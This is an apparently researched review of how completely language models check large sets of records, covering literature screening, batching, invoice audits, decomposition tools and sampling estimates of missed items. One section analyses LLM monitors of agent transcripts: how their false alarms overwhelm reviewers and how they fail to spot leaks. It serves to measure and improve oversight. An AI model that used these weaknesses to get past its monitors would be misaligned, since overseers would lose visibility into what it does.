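*Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* points out that many published tests give a model one record per prompt. Putting several records in each prompt is cheaper. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) measured how this affects screening. They had Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini screen 6,642 records from five software engineering reviews under four conditions. The prompt contained either one record or 20, with or without a sentence giving the true share of relevant studies in that review.

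The extra sentence had little effect. With one study per prompt, it changed at most 2.3% of Llama's decisions in any review and at most 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's. In batches, it changed none of Llama's decisions. Depending on the review, batching itself changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

The table shows the effect of batching without the extra sentence. The last column uses the F2 score, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight:

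F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

| Relevant studies in the review | Change in share kept, Llama | Change in share kept, GPT-5-mini | Change in F2, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 of 1,812 (2.9%) | +7.8 points | −0.7 points | −0.092 |
| 71 of 2,048 (3.5%) | +4.3 points | +0.6 points | +0.096 |
| 160 of 1,527 (10.5%) | +3.5 points | −0.3 points | −0.034 |
| 166 of 955 (17.4%) | +10.5 points | +6.0 points | +0.043 |
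| 159 of 300 (53.0%) | −25.3 points | −11.0 points | −0.101 |

Screening studies in batches led Llama to include more of them when relevant studies were rare and far fewer when relevant studies made up half the review. Hida and colleagues suspect that the model compares the studies in a batch and drifts towards including a moderate share of them, but this is a guess because only one review had a high share of relevant studies. In that review, Llama switched about 78 studies from include to exclude and only about two the other way, and both models missed more relevant studies than without batching.

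In the review with 71 relevant studies, batching raised Llama's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though the model dropped 13 relevant studies that it had kept with the slower method. It newly included 101 studies, of which 29 were relevant, so recall rose by a net 16 studies, or about 23 percentage points.

Some of the changes in GPT-5-mini's decisions may have been random, since each condition ran only once. This is less likely for Llama, because its two batch runs gave identical decisions.

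The choice of model made a larger difference than batching in at least one case. In the review with 160 relevant studies, with one study per prompt and no extra sentence, Llama had a recall of 92.5% and an F2 of 0.705, compared with 36.9% and 0.409 for GPT-5-mini. These scores imply that Llama kept about 410 studies and missed 12 relevant ones, while GPT-5-mini kept about 81 and missed 101. Yet GPT-5-mini gave the right verdict on about 92% of all the studies and Llama on 82%, so a team that chose by accuracy would have picked GPT-5-mini.

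### Newer models and repeated runs

Newer models have not made screening reliable. Huotala and colleagues compared eight newer models with seven older ones on software engineering reviews, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing. The newer models averaged 0.365, only slightly above the older models' 0.347. If one study in 20 is relevant, a model that finds 80% of the relevant studies and wrongly keeps 15% of the irrelevant ones scores 0.37.

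Scores differed more between reviews than between models. Rewriting unclear criteria raised recall slightly, and the models mostly agreed with one another. This suggests that many errors come from the criteria or from information missing from the abstracts. For example, the criterion "the study reports an experiment with professional programmers" is hard to apply if the abstract mentions only "participants".

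A result from one review is therefore a weak guide to the next, so a team has to test a model on its own records. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reports one such test, in which Llama 3.3 found 67.5% of the relevant studies in a human-labelled sample and Llama 4 Scout found 80%. The reviewers concluded that neither model should exclude studies without human review.

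Running the same model again gives a different list. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions and files. Recall was nearly the same, but the runs disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records, and 29 eligible studies appeared in only one of the two lists. Merging the lists would have raised recall from about 82.5% to 87%. Both runs missed the same 40 or so eligible studies, which were most of the studies each run missed. If the misses had been independent, the runs would have shared only about ten.

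The same study gives an early sign that the amount of text per request matters. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 both found fewer eligible studies when they received all the records at once than when they received them in several files.

### When the agent must also find the evidence

Screening starts from a fixed set of records. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) instead tested agents that had to search for studies themselves and then write a review's conclusion in one paragraph. Their benchmark, SciConBench, takes its questions from Cochrane reviews. Language models split the experts' conclusion into single facts, about ten per review, and another model decides whether the agent's paragraph supports each one. Recall is the share of these facts that the paragraph supports.

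The test software blocks the published review and other pages that would reveal the answer, because an agent could otherwise look them up. According to Princeton University's *SciConBench* page, the team adds newly published reviews every month, which reduces the chance that a model saw the answers in training. The September 2026 update used 185 reviews. The table shows four of the seven models.

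| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.1% | 26.4% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46.3% | 28.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.0% | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.2% | 30.0% | 29.9% |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 score and covered 45% of the experts' facts. Claude Opus 5.5 covered slightly more, but the expert review supported a much smaller share of what it wrote. Claude Opus 5.5 also gave no answer for five of the reviews.

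A recall of 45% can result from the agents searching badly or reading badly. If an agent finds the evidence for a share s of the facts and correctly reports a share t of those, its recall is s × t. Recall is therefore 0.45 whether an agent finds the evidence for 90% of the facts and correctly reports half of those, or finds it for half and correctly reports 90%. Better search would greatly improve the second agent's recall but barely change the first's.

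Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of agents at work. They found failures in drawing the conclusion in 18, such as turning "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, and failures in searching for or choosing sources in six. The sample is small, but a test of OpenEvidence, a commercial service for doctors, is consistent with this pattern. The service covered only about 54% of the facts, even though the researchers did not block the published reviews.

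An agent can fail to cover a fact without having overlooked it. If the experts wrote that a drug "may reduce" deaths and the agent wrote that it "reduces" them, the fact counts as missing because the certainty differs. An agent may also have read about a side effect and left it out to keep to one paragraph. Scoring also involves judgment, and two doctors who scored the same facts agreed on whether a paragraph covered them in 83% of cases. SciConBench therefore tests the whole job of writing a review, and its recall is not comparable with the screening figures.

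### From a sample to every transaction

Auditors traditionally test a sample of a company's transactions because people can't read them all. A model can check every one, which removes what auditing standards call sampling risk, the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the same test would give on all the transactions. Checking them all does not remove non-sampling risk, which covers other causes of a wrong conclusion, such as reading an invoice and failing to see that it breaks a rule.

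Suppose 20 of a company's 10,000 invoices break a rule. An auditor who picks 200 at random and judges each correctly will find 0.4 breaches on average, and has a one-in-three chance of finding any. A model that reads all 10,000, catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the valid invoices will find 18 breaches, far more than the auditor, but will also raise about 100 false alarms.

The comparison changes when neither the auditor nor the model finds a breach. If a share p of the invoices broke the rule, the chance of seeing no breach in a random sample of 200 would be about (1 − p)^200, which is below 5% once p exceeds 1.5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of the invoices are in breach. The auditor can't draw a similar conclusion from the model's empty report without knowing the model's recall on invoices like these. The model checks 50 times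 as many invoices, but it would also report nothing if it couldn't recognise the breach.

Errors of this kind also tend to repeat. Suppose eight of the 20 breaches depend on a spending limit in an annex that the model never received. The model will miss all eight no matter how many times it reads the invoices, so its recall can't exceed 60%. An auditor who has the annex would recognise any of the eight that appeared in the sample.

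A model that checks every invoice may still miss some breaches. If a company has paid some bills twice, no single invoice is wrong, so a model that reads them one at a time will miss the duplicates. An ordinary program can sort the invoices by supplier and amount and list the matches in seconds.

The screening studies are a rough guide to contract review and legal discovery, in which lawyers must hand over every document relevant to a case. These tasks have the same structure as screening, but abstracts are short and mostly self-contained. The meaning of a contract clause can depend on a definition 40 pages earlier, and the meaning of an email can depend on the messages before it. Qian and colleagues found that company accounts pose problems even in short excerpts.

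### Monitoring for rare events

A company may use a model to continuously monitor server logs for signs of a break-in, or transcripts of what its AI agents have done. Low recall can come from reading too few records or from failing to recognise harm. A monitor that reads a random tenth of all sessions and recognises 99% of the harmful ones among them has a recall of about 10%, as does one that reads every session but recognises only a tenth of the harmful ones. Reading more sessions would raise recall in the first case, but the second requires a monitor that is better at recognising harm.

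Harmful events are usually much rarer than breaches in an audit or relevant studies in a search, which makes false alarms the main difficulty. If a share b of the records is harmful, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless records that trigger an alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

If a monitor with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate checks 100,000 records, only one of which is harmful, it will almost certainly flag the harmful record, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Each alarm therefore has about a 0.1% chance of being real. The next table keeps recall at 99% and varies the false-alarm rate.

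| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 records | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% |

For comparison, otto-SR wrongly kept 2.1% of the irrelevant records in Cao's test. That error rate is excellent for a review team, but a monitor with the same rate would raise 2,100 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless records.

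Accuracy does not help in choosing a monitor for such rare events. A program that never raises an alarm classifies 99.999% of the records in this example correctly, while the monitor with 99% recall classifies only 99% correctly.

False alarms can also lower recall, because people may not have time to read every alarm. If a security team can read only 50 of the 1,001 alarms and picks them at random, it has about a 5% chance of reading the real one. The company's recall is then about 5%, even though the monitor's is still 99%. Ranking the alarms by how serious they look improves those odds only if real alarms tend to rank above false ones.

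A second check on the alarms can reduce the load. If it keeps 95% of real events and 1% of false alarms, about ten false alarms remain and overall recall falls to 94%. This calculation assumes the two checks err independently. If both tend to flag the same harmless events, such as an administrator's unusual but legitimate login, far more than ten false alarms will remain.

Language models acting as monitors can read an entire session and still fail to recognize a leak. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, had nine models read short sessions in which an assistant gave a user some personal information, and decide whether any of it belonged to someone else. In the easiest version, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, and a 20-line program classified every session correctly. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share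 of leaks caught and the share of clean sessions passed, averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models read every session in full, and they surely could tell a blood type from an address. Their average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8% when the prompt told them to check whether the value was of the right kind. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may need less prompting. But 83.8% is still far too low when harm is rare. If the error rate were the same for leaks and clean sessions, the monitor would raise about 16,000 false alarms per 100,000 sessions.

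Some questions also need information from outside the transcript. When Xu gave six models the value stored in the user's record, they were right 68.2% of the time on average. When the models also had an explicit rule for comparing that value with the assistant's reply, all six were right every time. An ordinary program could make the same comparison when the reply has a fixed format.

These sessions were short, and some monitors that are reliable on short sessions do much worse on long ones. A company that tests its monitor on brief examples should therefore also measure recall on sessions as long as those its agents produce.

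## Experiments with splitting the work: batches, programs and recursive calls

Models that check short inputs well often do much worse on long ones. One remedy is decomposition, in which a program splits the check into smaller model calls and combines their results. The method can be as simple as asking one question per item or as elaborate as having an agent start thousands of other agents.

### Making sure every item comes back

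The basic procedure has four steps:

1. A program gives every item an identifier, such as a claim number or a line number.
2. A model judges the items, one at a time or in small batches, and returns each identifier with a verdict.
3. The program compares the identifiers it sent with those that came back. It sends any missing items again and rejects identifiers it never sent.
4. When every identifier has come back exactly once, the program lists the relevant items and computes the total.

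The comparison takes a few lines of Python:

```
sent = [item["id"] for item in items]
back = [v["id"] for v in verdicts]
missing = set(sent) - set(back)
invented = set(back) - set(sent)
repeated = {i for i in back if back.count(i) > 1}
```

Suppose a model receives the twelve expense claims and returns verdicts for claims 1 to 10, 12 and 14. A program that only counted the verdicts would find twelve and accept them. Comparing the claim numbers with the original list would show that claim 11 has no verdict and that claim 14 doesn't exist.

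The model must return each item's identifier with its verdict. If it returns only a list of verdicts and skips the fourth item, every later verdict is matched to the wrong item. The program can detect that a verdict is missing, but not which one.

| Error | What happens with the identifier check |
|---|---|
| The model skips an item | The program asks about it again |
| The model invents an item | The program rejects it |
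| The model returns an item twice | The program finds the repeat |
| The model loses count | The program computes the total |
| The model misjudges an item | The error remains |
| The model gives one item's verdict to another | The error remains |
| The rule depends on items in different prompts | The error remains |

A model that answers "no" a hundred times for a batch of a hundred items also passes the check, so a returned identifier doesn't prove that the model considered the item.

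Even if the program adds correctly, its total can be wrong because the model misjudged some messages. If 100 of 3,000 messages are complaints, and the model recognises 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other messages, the program will add 95 and 29 and report 124 complaints.

Some rules that span several items are easier to check if the model extracts facts from each item instead of judging it. To find two claims for the same dinner, the model can record the restaurant, date and amount of each claim, and a program can then look for matches. For the conflicting memos in Pham and colleagues' test, the facts would include the teacher, course and time. This works only if someone knows in advance which facts will matter.

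*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes LLM-Map, a tool that automates most of this procedure. It reads items from a file, sends each to a model in a separate call, and records whether the item is pending, running, completed or failed. If a reply has the wrong format, the tool sends the model a description of the error and retries, up to a set limit. The format check can confirm that a verdict is "yes" or "no", but not that it is correct. Users also need to look at the failed items, because a script that counts only the "yes" verdicts will treat those items as irrelevant.

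### How many items to put in a prompt

Judging one item per call means sending the same instructions every time, so many users put several items in each prompt to save money. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested batching on 3,962 tweets that trained assistants had labelled. Eight models classified the tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000, answering up to four questions about each tweet, such as whether it was about content moderation.

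Six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy when the batch grew from one tweet to 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets. The Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points at that size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, and the scoring program could not read many of their replies.

An auditor may also want to check each item against several rules at once. When Pipal and colleagues asked up to ten questions about each tweet in the same prompt, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy on single questions. With 25 questions, seven of the models lost 1.6 to 6.1 points. A prompt of the same length with four questions and filler text did not cause this loss, so the number of questions mattered more than the amount of text.

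These results are weaker evidence about searches for rare items. Fifty-nine percent of the tweets were relevant to content moderation, but when relevant items are rare, missing them barely lowers accuracy.

*Judged in Company* gives more reason for caution. The researchers had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 online comments for harm and grade 2,000 short student answers. As mentioned earlier, 11% to 22% of verdicts changed when the researchers assigned the items to new random batches of 25. Renaming the identifiers or rewording the instructions changed only 4% to 8%. Qwen3-4B marked one student's answer correct when grading it alone, partly correct in two batches, and correct in a third. It gave its chosen grade a probability of at least 85% each time.

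Average accuracy can hide such changes because new errors and new corrections cancel out. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 items, first alone and then in batches:

| | Right in a batch | Wrong in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 725 | 75 |
| Wrong alone | 75 | 125 |

The model is right 80% of the time under both conditions, but 150 verdicts differ. In general, if the error rates are e₁ and e₂, and the model is wrong both times on a share e₁₂ of the items, the share of verdicts that change is

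e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

Pipal and colleagues measured how close e₁ and e₂ are, while *Judged in Company* also measured the changes, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

Even a small influence from the other items can change many verdicts. Suppose a model gives each item a score and answers "yes" if the score is above a threshold. If the scores from two different batches have a correlation of 1 − D, and half the items are above the threshold, the share of verdicts that change is roughly

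√(2D)/π

when D is small. With D = 0.01, about 4.5% of verdicts change, and with D = 0.10, about 14% do. The items that change are mostly close to the threshold. On a clearer task, deciding whether restaurant and shop reviews deserved at least four stars, new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions.

An item's position in the batch and the order of the other items caused most of the changes. The model's earlier answers could also influence its later ones. When the researchers swapped the verdicts it had already written for verdicts from another batch, 7% to 23% of its next decisions changed.

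Smaller batches did not help much. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those the model made on single items, compared with 12% to 23% with 50 items. Voting was also inefficient. The researchers ran each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, but more than half of the changes between batches remained.

Judging items one at a time was not always more accurate than judging them in batches. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the majority verdict from 15 batches differed from the verdict on the item alone, the human label matched the batch verdict more often. The advantage of judging items alone is that the verdict on one employee's claim can't depend on other claims in the prompt.

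Batching can also reduce the number of items a model reports. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches, although it ranked them by harm about equally well both ways. In an audit, a drop that large could cause a model to miss many items.

Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions between batches. The main experiments did not include leading commercial models, but batching also changed some of GPT-5-mini's decisions in the screening tests. An auditor can measure the effect without knowing the correct answers by running a few hundred items both ways and counting the decisions that change.

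### What separate calls cost

Judging items separately is cheaper if the provider caches the instructions, which means it stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when later prompts begin with the same text. *Judged in Company* gives formulas for the cost, where S is the instruction length, L the item length, k the number of items per batch, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. Its example uses S = 2,000, L = 200, k = 20 and c = 0.1.

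| Procedure | Cost per item | Example, in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One item, no caching | S + L | 2,200 |
| One item, cached instructions | c·S + L | 400 |
| Batch, no caching | S/k + L | 300 |
| Batch, cached instructions | c·S/k + L | 210 |

Caching alone cuts the input cost of separate calls by 82%. Batches of 20 are still cheaper, but batches of five without caching would use 600 input tokens per item, which costs more than separate calls with caching. When cached tokens are a tenth of the price, an uncached batch is cheaper than separate cached calls only if it has more than ten items.

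The formulas leave out the model's replies and the one-time cost of storing the instructions. Providers cache only text above a minimum length, from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. The instructions also have to come before the item to be cached.

If the model reasons about each item, the output can cost far more than the input. Pipal and colleagues list Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so 500 tokens of reasoning cost as much as 2,500 input tokens. Each item then costs as much as 2,900 input tokens in a separate call and 2,710 in a cached batch, so batching saves less than 7%. Separate calls also give each item its own output limit.

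### Counting by parts

A model can also split a count into parts within a single prompt. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, gave models lists of one repeated word, divided by vertical bars:

apple, apple, apple, apple | apple, apple | apple, apple, apple

The model had to write the count for each part (4, 2 and 3) before giving the total (9). The researchers compared this with lists without bars and with answers that gave only the total. For lists of 91 to 100 items, they used parts of 15 to 25 items.

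| Method, 91 to 100 items | GPT-4o exactly right | Gemini 2.5 Pro exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| No bars, total only | 24% | 20% |
| No bars, step by step | 26% | 60% |
| Bars, total only | 11% | 79% |
| Bars, with a count for each part | 86% | 91% |

GPT-4o needed both the bars and the written counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well with the bars alone, possibly because it counted the parts in its hidden reasoning.

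The bars reset the model's running count, which keeps each count small enough to be accurate. If the model doesn't write the counts down, it may report one part as the total. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama 3 8B's wrong totals equaled the size of the largest part.

Most of the remaining errors came from miscounting a part. GPT-4o always added its own counts correctly, while Qwen2.5 7B did so 86% of the time, so a program that does the addition would help the weaker model more. With about five parts and no errors in addition, GPT-4o's 86% accuracy on the total count corresponds to about 97% accuracy on each part.

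A program that can insert a bar after every 20 items can also count them, so the method adds nothing for such lists. It may be more useful when identifying the items requires judgment and the text is already divided, as when a model counts the complaints on each page of a report. Hasani and colleagues do not expect it to work when the parts depend on one another.

### Letting the model write the loop

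In the procedures so far, a person decides how to split the work. Zhang and colleagues leave that decision to the model in what they call a Recursive Language Model. It works in five steps:

1. A program stores the whole input as a variable. The model sees only a short description, such as the input's length and its first few words.
2. The model writes code to print parts of the input and learn how it is organised.
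3. The program runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the output.
4. The model writes more code that cuts the input into pieces, calls a language model on them and stores the replies.
5. The model combines the replies and names the variable that holds the answer, which the program returns to the user.

To count spam messages, the model could write:

```
labels = []
for line in context.split("\n"):
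    labels.append(llm_query("Is this spam? Answer yes or no: " + line))
answer = labels.count("yes")
```

The loop reaches every line, and Python does the counting. But this code would also miss a reply of "Yes." because of the capital letter and full stop. A format check such as the one in LLM-Map would catch that.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 50 Oolong questions, which require the model to label thousands of short questions by topic and combine the labels. They also wrote 20 harder questions, called Oolong-Pairs. One asks for every pair of users who have both asked at least one question about a number or a place. Either GPT-5 or Qwen3-Coder wrote the code, and GPT-5 passed the pieces to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

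| Method | Oolong, 131,000 tokens | Oolong-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single pass | 44.0 | under 0.1 |
| GPT-5, code without model calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, code with model calls | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, single pass | 36.0 | under 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code without model calls | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code with model calls | 48.0 | 23.1 |

The Oolong-Pairs scores are F1 percentages. The improvement there is so large partly because code can produce a long answer from a much shorter list. In one run the answer had 10,731 pairs, which is the number of pairs that 147 users can form. If a model correctly identifies those users, a program can write out all the pairs without error, whereas a model that answers directly has to write every pair. Missing one of the 147 users removes 146 pairs, and missing 10% of them would reduce the recall of pairs to about 81%.

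On Oolong itself, GPT-5 did worse with code alone than in a single pass. Without model calls, the code had to rely on keywords, but deciding whether a question asks for a place requires understanding the question.

The models did not always use those calls well. Zhang and colleagues saw them split the input into equal pieces or search it for keywords, but never use a more complex strategy. A keyword search can answer a question about one fact with little compute, but when a model must check every item, the search misses relevant items that use other words. In one example on Oolong, Qwen3-Coder numbered the questions in each batch but asked for only the labels, one per line, and then split the reply at the line breaks. If the reply left out a label, later labels would go to the wrong questions.

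Costs were also unpredictable. With GPT-5, an Oolong question cost $0.43 on average with the full method and $0.14 in a single pass. Across the tasks compared, the median run was cheaper than a single pass, but a few long runs were much more expensive. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. Some models submitted their plan as the final answer. On short inputs, GPT-5 did slightly better without the method.

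*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of these tests in a single run with 20 questions per condition. DeepSeek v3.2's Oolong score rose from 0% to 42.1% when it could call models on pieces of the input. But on the simpler task of finding one hidden phrase, its accuracy fell from 100% to 70%, and the time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to as much as 344.5. Delays were longest when the called models could make further calls of their own, which sometimes led to endless requests. The exact scores are uncertain because the test was so small, but a roughly hundredfold delay is unlikely to be due to chance.

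Models can learn to split the work better. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B the same tools on eight sets of long tasks. Before training, it called another model in 43% of runs and reached the limit of 40 steps in 33%. After training on examples of successful runs, those figures were 97% and 1%. Its score rose from 33.3 to 43.2 on the game transcripts in Oolong-real, and from 19.1 to 39.8 on CTC-Bench, a collection of difficult tasks that includes finding contradictions. The researchers designed the training tasks to require the same strategies as the test tasks, so the gains may be smaller on kinds of checks they did not anticipate.

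### Subagents and fixed loops

The calls in a Recursive Language Model can answer questions about a piece of text, but they can't open files or run code themselves. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* replaces them with subagents that can. The main agent writes a script that starts a subagent for each record or group of records. Each subagent works separately and writes its result to a shared file, and the script then combines the results.

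The researchers tested this on 199 Oolong-synth questions with inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The first three scores in the table come from an earlier study by another team.

| Method | Model | Oolong score |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | GPT-5 | 59.2% |
| Recursive Language Model | GPT-5 | 64.4% |
| Coding agent | GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| Subagents | GPT-5 | 81.4% |
| Subagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% |

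Even with subagents, GPT-5 scored lower on longer inputs. It scored 94.5% on inputs of 8,000 tokens and 66.7% on inputs of 4 million, though each length had only 14 to 16 questions. It scored 69.3% on questions with a number as the answer and 87.3% on questions about which user fits a description. A few wrong labels can change a count without changing which user has the most spam.

The main agent can also fail to start the procedure. The researchers report in one place that it wrote a script for every question, but in another that it answered a few directly, mostly on long inputs. They did not measure how answering directly affected the results.

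Ehrlich and Blackman take the loop out of the model's control. The agent calls LLM-Map once with a file, a question and an answer format, and an ordinary program runs the loop. The model therefore can't leave out error handling or stop after the first thousand records. It still has to prepare the file correctly and write a script to combine the results.

Ehrlich and Blackman tested Volt, their coding agent with this tool, and Anthropic's Claude Code on Oolong. Both used Claude Opus 4.6 and could pass simpler work to Claude Haiku 4.5. Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3. Claude Code scored slightly higher on inputs of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but Volt scored higher at every length from 32,000 tokens to a million. At 512,000 tokens, Volt scored 42.4 points higher than Opus 4.6 alone, and Claude Code scored 29.8 points higher.

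The model sometimes recognised the public dataset behind the questions, which makes the comparison less reliable. In one case, Claude Code matched all 3,182 questions in the input to labels it already knew. Ehrlich and Blackman excluded such cases from their main results. Including them reduces Volt's lead from 4.5 to 2.3 points. Ehrlich and Blackman also work for the company that develops Volt, so an independent test on new data would be more convincing.

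Even with a loop that processes every record, Volt's average was well below 100. Wrong labels probably explain part of this, since retries and format checks can't correct a label that is plausible but wrong.

### Where to cut and what to merge

All these methods cut the input, and a cut in the wrong place can split an item. Suppose a contract of 100,000 tokens contains clauses of up to 200 tokens. Cutting it into ten equal pieces without regard to the clauses could split up to nine of them. If a clause is split between two pieces, the model may not recognise a breach in either.

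The best solution is to cut between items, which a program can easily do with log lines or numbered claims. The standard instructions for Recursive Language Models include a less careful example that takes the first 10,000 characters, wherever they end. If a program can't detect where items begin, it can make neighbouring pieces overlap by at least the length of the longest item. In the contract, an overlap of 200 tokens ensures every clause is complete in at least one piece. The model then reads 11 pieces and about 2% more text.

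Overlap creates duplicates, because a clause in the shared text can appear in two answers. Merging entries with the same wording can remove real items as well. For example, a log may contain three identical lines for three failed logins in the same second. The program should instead merge entries by their position in the original file, such as the line number, so that it removes only copies created by the overlap.

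Even when an item isn't cut in two, the call can lack information needed to check it, such as a definition 40 pages earlier. The program can put the definitions into the instructions for every call. If cached tokens are a tenth of the price, 10,000 tokens of definitions add the cost of 1,000 ordinary input tokens to each item. This works if someone knows which definitions apply, but it doesn't help when an item is connected to another part of the document in a way nobody expected.

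### When the items have no identifiers

A program can number every line of a log, but it can't number the sensors in a technical description until someone has found them. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) developed a method called EVE for cases where the items must first be found. They tested it on 100 patents, using four models to identify control-system parts such as sensors and actuators (devices that carry out commands).

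EVE first asks for the complete list up to four times, with a different prompt each time, and merges the answers. It then asks up to four questions about each entry and keeps the entries that receive enough votes. These questions also help it recognise different names for the same part.

| Procedure | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 65.6% | 57.3% | 56.3% |
| Two lists merged | 87.8% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
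| Four lists merged | 92.1% | 16.9% | 27.8% |
| Four lists merged, then four checks | 81.4% | 73.8% | 73.5% |

The second list recovered about as many omissions as an independent attempt would. If every part had a 65.6% chance of appearing in each list, two lists would find 88.2% of the parts. Four would find 98.6%, but EVE found only 92.1%, so some parts were probably hard to find with any of the prompts. Chen and Fleming recommend two attempts as the best value for money.

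Validation raised precision greatly but removed more than a tenth of the correct entries in the four lists. With only one validation question per entry, recall was even lower, at 73.6%. A team that would rather check extra entries than miss correct ones might keep the entries that fail the vote in a separate list for a person to review.

Merging names proved harder than rejecting wrong entries. A patent may call the same device "front radar" in one place and "obstacle detection sensor" in another. When Chen and Fleming asked a model whether two such names meant the same thing, without showing it the document, it usually answered no. Asking whether the names referred to the same part in that patent worked better, but not perfectly. Merging errors can leave duplicates in the list or remove a real part.

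EVE then builds a longer answer from the list of parts. A safety analysis has to consider combinations of a sensor, a controller, an actuator and a way the control action could be unsafe. A program generates the combinations with nested loops, and a model can then describe each one separately. Five sensors, two controllers, three actuators and four kinds of unsafe action give 120 combinations. When the models wrote the cases freely, they produced an average of four per patent, compared with 111 when a program generated them.

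The loops also multiply mistakes in the list of parts, so the larger number does not measure accuracy. If recall were 81.4% and precision 73.8% for each of the three kinds of part, and the errors were independent, the program would generate only about 54% of the real combinations, and about 40% of the combinations it generated would consist entirely of real parts. A person can correct a list of ten parts much more easily than the hundred combinations a program builds from it, so it is better to review the list before the loops run.

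## How to estimate what a finished check has missed

Statistical methods can estimate how many relevant items a finished check has missed, or put an upper limit on the number. Nobody can calculate recall directly, because the total number of relevant items is unknown. A second look at the answer doesn't solve this. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* proves that certifying a list as complete means checking everything left off it.

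### Sampling what the model did not flag

Suppose a model checks 10,000 invoices and flags 180, and an accountant confirms that all 180 break a rule. Any missed breaches are among the other 9,820. The accountant picks 300 of these at random, reads them carefully and finds no breach.

As in the earlier example of an auditor's sample, the chance of seeing no breach in n random invoices is about (1 − p)^n if a share p of the pile breaks a rule. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

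p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 300, the accountant can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the unflagged invoices are breaches, or 98 invoices. Recall may therefore be as low as 180/(180 + 98), or 65%.

| Random sample with no breach | Upper bound on missed breaches | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98 | 65% |
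| 1,000 | 29 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 95% |

To put an upper bound of about ten on the misses, the accountant needs to read a sample of about 3,000 invoices, almost a third of the pile. The rule slightly overestimates the sample size because it doesn't account for each invoice read leaving fewer in which a breach could remain. An exact calculation gives about 2,500.

If the 300 invoices include one breach, the best estimate is 33 missed breaches and a recall of 85%. The upper bound rises to about 155, which lowers the worst-case recall to 54%.

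The accountant has to draw the sample at random, rather than take the latest 300 invoices or those of one supplier, and can't keep drawing samples until one is clean. If the model missed 1% of the pile, a single sample of 300 would be clean about 5% of the time, but at least one of ten such samples would be clean about 40% of the time.

The bound also assumes that the accountant recognises every breach in the sample. An accountant who recognises only 80% of them has in effect read 240 invoices, and the worst-case recall falls to 59%. A checker can also flag items that are sound, and scaling up the sample multiplies these mistakes. An extreme example comes from *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The researchers had GPT-5 recheck 50 of the about 2,800 answers that a detector had passed in each test condition. GPT-5 counted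 sound medical advice as unsupported if it was not in the three passages supplied with the question, so wordy answers failed more often. Each mistaken failure added 56 answers to the estimate of missed hallucinations. The Qwen model had the lowest rate of confirmed hallucinations, 0.97%, but the highest estimated rate, 96%. The researchers therefore did not use the estimate as their main result.

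### Elusion tests in legal discovery

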